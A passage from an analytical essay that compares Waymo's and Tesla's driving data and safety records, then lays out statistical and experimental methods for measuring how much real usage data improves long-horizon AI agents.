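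Logged agent traces have the same gap, but an AI developer can often fill it by restarting the real software. Waymo, by contrast, has to model how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave, and its models may be wrong. In the study by Baniodeh and colleagues, the simulation's reactive road users were trained to imitate recorded ones, so even the simulation depended on real driving data.

### Simulating what the fleet has never encountered

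Waymo's newer simulator, the Waymo World Model, is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, most of which presumably had nothing to do with Waymo. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Engineers can add a tornado or an elephant in the road with a text description. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulated drive.

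This weakens the argument that only a huge fleet can provide data on rare situations. But a generated elephant may look right without moving like a real one, and Waymo's announcement includes examples but no measurement of how much they improve the driving.

Waymo maintains that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce what its software encounters when it drives without a human. It also argues that human supervisors may unconsciously prevent problems that the software would have had on its own. Waymo's driverless miles now far exceed its manually driven ones.

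That argument could apply to long-horizon agents, since users often steer them during a session. But an AI developer can leave an agent alone in a practice environment for hours without endangering anyone. Waymo also has an interest in stressing driverless experience because its long head start is its biggest competitive advantage, as Axios points out.

### Does more driving data produce better driving?

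Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with up to 118 million parameters, on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving. The models learned to predict where the Waymo car and nearby road users would go over the next 11 seconds. As training compute grew, predictions improved steadily and fewer simulated drives failed. A drive counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had.

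Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that more data and computing can improve real-world driving. The best use of ten times as much computing was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

The study doesn't isolate the marginal value of the data, because model size increased along with the amount of data. It also contains no usage data in the sense that matters for agents, because all the recordings came from Waymo's safety drivers at the wheel, and Baniodeh and colleagues excluded miles the software had driven. The closest equivalent in agent training is expert demonstrations.

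In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of data. They trained the same kind of model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, although training on more data also used more computing. They measured the distance between where the model predicted the car would be in three seconds and where it actually was. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this error by 2.6%, from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres.

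Reducing the error by another 5% would take an estimated 273,000 additional hours of driving data, 33 times the amount already used. A larger model matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours. In this range, increasing the model's size reduced the data needed by more than 5,000 hours.

Past a certain point, better predictions also stopped producing better driving. Naumann and colleagues put their models in control of a car on simulated highways with little traffic. The average distance the car travelled before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. The researchers partly blame compounding mistakes in models that learn by imitation, and suggest adding examples of recovering from mistakes or training the model in the simulator.

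Waymo's simulated results kept improving with scale, so this plateau isn't inevitable. Waymo's models received positions instead of raw images, and its dataset was more than 50 times as large as the other study's. The two studies also defined failure differently.

Most hours of driving are repetitive. In the NVIDIA dataset, the car was simply keeping to its lane about 92% of the time. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. This supports Tesla's use of triggers, and more generally the view that selecting logs well matters more than collecting more of them.

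A small fleet can also learn from other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the recorded movements of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car. Ten miles of observation were worth two to three miles of demonstration, but a Waymo car can record many other road users at once. All the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so the result may not hold for footage from elsewhere.

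### Miles and crashes

Waymo calculates that over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That implies Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers.

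TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study that also found a large difference. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter than Waymo's, which covers about 700 times the distance. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim to investors in July. At the human crash rate that Waymo's figures imply, human drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 24% chance of none. Even if "notable" covers every injury crash, Tesla's record was too short to show that its robotaxis were safer than human drivers, which would have taken about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

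The service has grown since then. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimated that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis in October, when it opened a review of a petition alleging that they speed in school zones. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched its purpose-built taxi. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened during higher-speed trials with a test driver.

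Tesla has far more experience with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which customers use in their own cars. Tesla says this system has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. That figure isn't comparable with Waymo's because it measures the software together with a person who can intervene. The mix of roads differs too. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) notes that only 42% of the system's miles were off the highway in Tesla's October report, up from 36% in November 2025.

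Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes involving the company's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026 and argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven. Outsiders can't easily check either side's account. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions in federal crash records limit what the public can learn.

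### The freeway closures

Waymo has a large lead in driverless miles, but its cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In May 2026, videos showed them driving into freeway construction zones. One passenger described a car that "blasted through cones" and swerved around trucks (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo stopped freeway rides for two months and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reports that the new software improved how the cars recognise such scenes and choose routes.

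Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that another car had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow everyone down to clear the road ahead. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

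This kind of failure was already familiar by November, so the closure was not simply a rare event that simulation hadn't covered. Waymo had recordings from the spring, and its published process includes testing fixes in simulation before release. The 2025 scaling study's dataset also included construction zones and road closures. It is unclear whether Waymo had simulated a closure like the one on Route 101. If it had, the simulated version probably differed from the real one in some way that mattered.

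The episode is good evidence that real use can expose a failure that simulation and earlier recordings missed. It is weaker evidence for collecting enormous amounts of usage data. Three cars entered the same closure on the same day, presumably because they ran the same software, and a recording from any one of them would have revealed the problem.

### How far the comparison applies to software agents

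An agent can practise on the date test with the real code, reset exactly after each attempt, whereas a traffic simulator is always an imitation. Waymo's argument for real miles is therefore much weaker when applied to programming. It is stronger for work that depends on other people, such as handling an angry customer or arranging a meeting, because a developer has to simulate those people just as Waymo simulates other drivers.

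Failure also does less harm in software. Reflection's model could make over 100 million attempts because a failed one hurt nobody. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that a car on the road can't "hit refresh". Some agents have the same problem once customers use them, because they can't take back an email and can't always reverse a payment. But they can still do most of their practice where mistakes don't matter.

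The driving studies also provide little evidence about long-horizon skill, though they are more useful for understanding rare situations and the limits of imitation. Waymo's models predicted 11 seconds ahead, and its simulated tests lasted 30 seconds. A taxi trip takes longer, but a poor lane change in the first minute rarely affects how the car handles a junction half an hour later, whereas an early mistake in an agent's long task can affect every later step.

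The two companies differ in much more than their data. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. Its cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, use detailed maps, and have a separate safety system that checks every path the driving software generates. Waymo runs its own taxis in selected metropolitan areas, whereas Tesla has to sell its cars to consumers, which makes expensive sensors harder to include. Any of these differences could explain much of Waymo's lead. Data from millions of customers' cars hasn't been enough to put Tesla ahead, but it may still have helped a great deal.

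## How the marginal value of usage data could be measured

Unlike anyone comparing Waymo with Tesla, an agent developer can train two versions of a model that differ only in their usage data.

### A definition

Let $S(C, E, D, U)$ be the average test score of models trained with compute $C$, environments $E$, human demonstrations $D$ and usage data $U$. The marginal value of some additional usage data $u$ is

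$$V = S(C, E, D, U+u) - S(C, E, D, U)$$

Training on the additional sessions takes computing power, so to keep $C$ equal, the developer has to use the same amount to train the other version, for example on more attempts in its environments. $V$ can therefore be negative if the sessions replace more useful practice.

The value of $V$ also depends on what else the model has learned from, so two developers could both measure it correctly and get very different answers. Suppose a test contains 100 tasks that an agent can't yet do. Usage data alone would teach it 30 of them and environments alone would teach it 40, but 20 tasks are in both groups. Usage data would then add 30 tasks for a developer with no environments but only 10 for one that has them. Other training can also make usage data more valuable, because people ask an agent for a payment system only after it has learned enough elsewhere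 to attempt one.

### Training with and without the logs

The most direct method is a matched ablation, which compares a model trained with usage data to an otherwise identical model trained without it. Any difference in capability too large to be chance comes from the usage data. The result applies only to the model size and amount of data tested.

Usage data is hard to keep out of the version meant to lack it, because it can also influence the choice of practice tasks. Cursor, for instance, chooses tasks to match what its users do. If both versions practise on such tasks, the comparison measures only the gain from training on the sessions themselves. The developer would need a third version, with tasks chosen without usage data, to measure the gain from task choice.

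A random sample of sessions may also be of little use for measuring how usage data affects long-horizon skill. *WorkBorne* (2026), which describes a way to generate long tasks, argues that most everyday tasks are shallow and that tasks requiring sustained work are exceptionally rare. A developer should therefore also train a version of the model on only its longest sessions.

No one seems to have published a matched ablation of usage logs on long-horizon agent tasks. Singhal and colleagues used synthetic traces. Part of Kongsilp's work in the simulated shop comes closer, although the customers weren't real and no attempt lasted more than 15 steps. Two groups of small agents judged their own attempts and trained on the ones they accepted, but only one group could read the customers' reactions. After two weeks, the group that could read them averaged 23.1 points and the other averaged 27.0.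 There were only nine agents in total and they differed widely, so the true effect of the reactions could be anything from a loss of about 27 points to a gain of about 19.

### Scaling curves and exchange rates

A developer can repeat the ablation with different amounts of data and plot a scaling curve. In *SynthAgent* (2025), for example, increasing the number of synthetic tasks per website from 20 to 500 raised web agents' average success rate from about 10.6% to 20.8%, or roughly 2.2 percentage points per doubling. A similar curve for usage data would show whether the ten-millionth session still helps. But each point needs its own training run, and the curve may flatten beyond the largest amount tested.

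With a curve for constructed tasks as well, the developer can calculate an exchange rate, the number of constructed tasks that would produce the same gain as a million sessions. Suppose the model already practises on 100,000 tasks, doubling them would add two points, and a million sessions add one point. Half a doubling would give the same gain, which means

$$100{,}000 \times (2^{1/2} - 1) \approx 41{,}000 \text{ tasks}$$

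At the $200 to $2,000 that specialist suppliers charge for a task, the million sessions would save the developer $8 million to $83 million. Generated tasks can be much cheaper. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes 37,484 command-line tasks, made by repeatedly extending tasks with known solutions, that cost about $0.05 each. At that price, 41,000 tasks would cost about $2,000, excluding the computing needed to train on them. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on a long-horizon command-line benchmark from about 18% to 22%. The value of the sessions therefore depends heavily on whether training on cheap tasks improves a model as much as training on expensive ones.

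For some skills, written tasks may not be able to replace usage data, however many the developer adds. If scores stopped rising as it added tasks but rose again when it added sessions from real users, that would be strong evidence that real use contains something the task writers had missed.

### Tests with live users

Cursor's A/B tests measured the combined effect of users' data and additional training. A company could isolate the data's effect by randomly assigning users to the two versions from a matched ablation. This would show how much the data helps customers, but people may bring harder work to the better version, which could skew the comparison.

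Giving everyone the same task avoids that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. The same design could compare versions of one model trained with and without usage data, and it would measure how well each works with a person over a long task. But these versions would probably differ much less than Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, so the test would need many participants, each working for a full day.

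### Dividing the credit among sources

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among several contributors. If $v(A)$ is the score after training on a set of sources $A$, the credit for source $i$ out of $n$ sources is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \not\ni i} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big)$$

A source's credit is the average gain from adding it, over every order in which the developer could add all the sources. In the 100-task example, usage data adds 30 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after environments, so its credit is 20. Measuring credit for usage data, environments, demonstrations and recorded computer work takes 16 training runs, one for each combination. A developer that already has environments should still use the 10-point gain when deciding whether to collect usage data.

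Influence functions estimate the effect of a single session without retraining. If $L_{\text{test}}$ is the model's error on a test and $L_z$ is its error on session $z$, giving that session slightly more weight in training changes the test error at a rate of about

$$-\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_z$$

The $\nabla$ terms measure how each error changes as the model's weights change, and $H$ measures the curvature of the training error. $H$ is far too large to calculate exactly for a frontier model, so researchers approximate it.

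This can help a developer find promising sessions, but adding up the individual estimates doesn't give the value of the whole log. If 1,000 sessions teach the same lesson, removing any one changes almost nothing, while removing all of them could matter a lot. The formula also assumes a fixed training set, but in reinforcement learning a session can change which attempts the model makes later.

### How many test tasks it takes

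Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. If two models each solve about half of 500 tasks, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, the models' scores must differ by 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, for the difference to be statistically significant. For a measured difference of 1 point to be significant, the test needs about 19,000 tasks. A test of that size would detect a true 1-point difference only half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 39,000 tasks.

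Giving both models the same tasks helps, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Two identical copies of that agent would get different results on at most a sixth of the tasks. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 3.6 points on 500 tasks, and lowering it to 1 point takes about 6,400 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the three-point gain Singhal and colleagues measured on it could be due to chance if each version attempted each task only once.

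Adding test tasks doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same training have scores with a standard deviation of one point, a single run with usage data and a single run without it must differ by about 2.8 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about eight runs with the data and eight without. A frontier developer can't repeat its whole training process 16 times, but it could start all the runs from a late checkpoint or use smaller models.

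Usage data may increase this variation. The final scores of Kongsilp's agents had a standard deviation of 0.2 points when they trained on true outcomes, but 23.1 points when they trained on customers' clear verdicts, probably because each agent then got at most seven lessons and some got none.

Measuring the difference on long tasks takes more time and money. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model, which typically takes one to two weeks, partly because staff have to repair broken tasks and check for cheating. An updated version of its test suite had 31 tasks longer than eight hours. With one attempt at each, two models' scores would have to differ by 25 points to be distinguishable from chance, or by about 14 if their results differed on as few tasks as those of the GPT-5 copies. Buying 19,000 tasks at suppliers' prices would cost $4 million to $38 million, and the total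 for long tasks would probably be near the top of that range.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses these tests to estimate an agent's 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent should have a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

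As METR (2026) explains, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is modelled as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%, imply a $\beta$ of roughly 0.6. A 7% longer horizon then raises success on tasks near the horizon by about one point. In the illustrative calculation of diminishing returns, doubling the usage data lengthened an agent's tasks by that same 7%. It could therefore take about 19,000 independent test results per model to detect the benefit of twice as much usage data.

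Current time-horizon estimates are much too imprecise to measure the marginal value of usage data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the estimate from 12 hours to about seven. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks.

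The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in these times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that stretches every human time by the same factor cancels out when the developer compares the horizons of two versions of a model on the same tasks, but the shortage of long tasks still affects the comparison.

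Equal percentage gains may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A developer should report the effect of usage data separately for each range of task lengths.

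METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Usage data might help most with judgement, since programs can't easily grade it. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. If two versions of a model both fail every time, the test can't show which is better.

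### What search engines gain from clicks

Economists have measured the value of usage data for search engines, which learn from what people click. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, by Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, came closest to a matched ablation. Cliqz, a small search engine, kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data on past searches. Klein and colleagues conclude that a small engine's algorithm can produce results about as good as Google's if it has enough data, and that rare queries explain the overall difference in quality. This supports the argument that usage data matters most for rare situations.

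Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's logs to see how results for new queries improved as searches accumulated. They measured quality by how often people clicked on a result (the click-through rate).

| Change in data | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 5,000 searches for a query | +6.1 points |
| From 300 to 1,900 searches for a query | +1.5 points |
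| Bing gets access to Google's data | +1.3 points, from 23.5% to 24.8% |

Each doubling of the data added roughly half a point. According to Allcott and colleagues, *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), which also followed new queries over time, found a slightly larger gain, about two points between 300 and 1,900 searches.

They also tested how much users care about search quality. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, they paid some Google users to switch to Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for part of that group. Reversing the results lowered Bing's market share by 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. Google's own experiments, cited in the 2024 US court ruling that the company was an illegal monopolist, similarly suggested that a substantial drop in quality would cost it little revenue.

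In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, the feedback loop added only about 1% to changes in market share, because data improved quality modestly and users responded weakly. That corresponds to an $ab$ of about 0.01 in the small model of the flywheel. They call this part of their work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions. Programmers probably also notice a better coding agent more readily than most people notice better search results, so $b$ could be much higher for agents.

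In sales forecasting, the kind of data matters as well as the amount. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) found that Amazon's forecasts for a product improved with diminishing returns as its sales history grew, but that adding more products generally didn't help. An agent might similarly improve at one customer's work through long experience with that customer, without learning much that helps anyone else.

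### Natural experiments

Outsiders can't train two versions of Claude that differ only in usage data, but they can look for events that changed a developer's supply of it. An acquisition can transfer a large log all at once, but in practice other things change at the same time, which makes the data's effect hard to isolate. When SpaceXAI trained Grok on Cursor's data, for example, it also made the model much larger.

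Consent rules can change more suddenly, as when GitHub gained access to many more Copilot sessions in April 2026. Comparing customers who opted out with those who didn't wouldn't measure the effect of the extra data, because both groups use the same models. Comparing models from before and after the change has the same weakness as Anthropic's before-and-after record.

A better approach is to compare different kinds of work within the same models. Anthropic, for example, excludes business accounts from training, so if training on consumers' sessions helped Claude a lot, it should have improved more on work that mainly consumers bring than on work that mainly businesses bring. Suppose its score rose by ten points on consumer work and seven on business work. The three-point difference would estimate what the sessions contributed, provided that both scores would otherwise have risen equally.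 That is doubtful, because Anthropic may build more practice tasks for the businesses that pay it most. A similar comparison could use tasks specific to regions whose users a developer excludes from training, such as filling in local tax forms or using local software, but it would have the same problem.

A developer could fix this by choosing the excluded work at random. It might take 400 software libraries, remove all sessions involving a random half of them, train one model on the rest, and compare its scores on tasks from the two halves. Variation between training runs would matter much less, because the same model would take every test. But this design measures only what the model learns about particular libraries. If the sessions also teach it to check its work or recover from a failed command, it will do so with all 400 libraries, and the comparison won't measure those skills, which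 matter most on long tasks.
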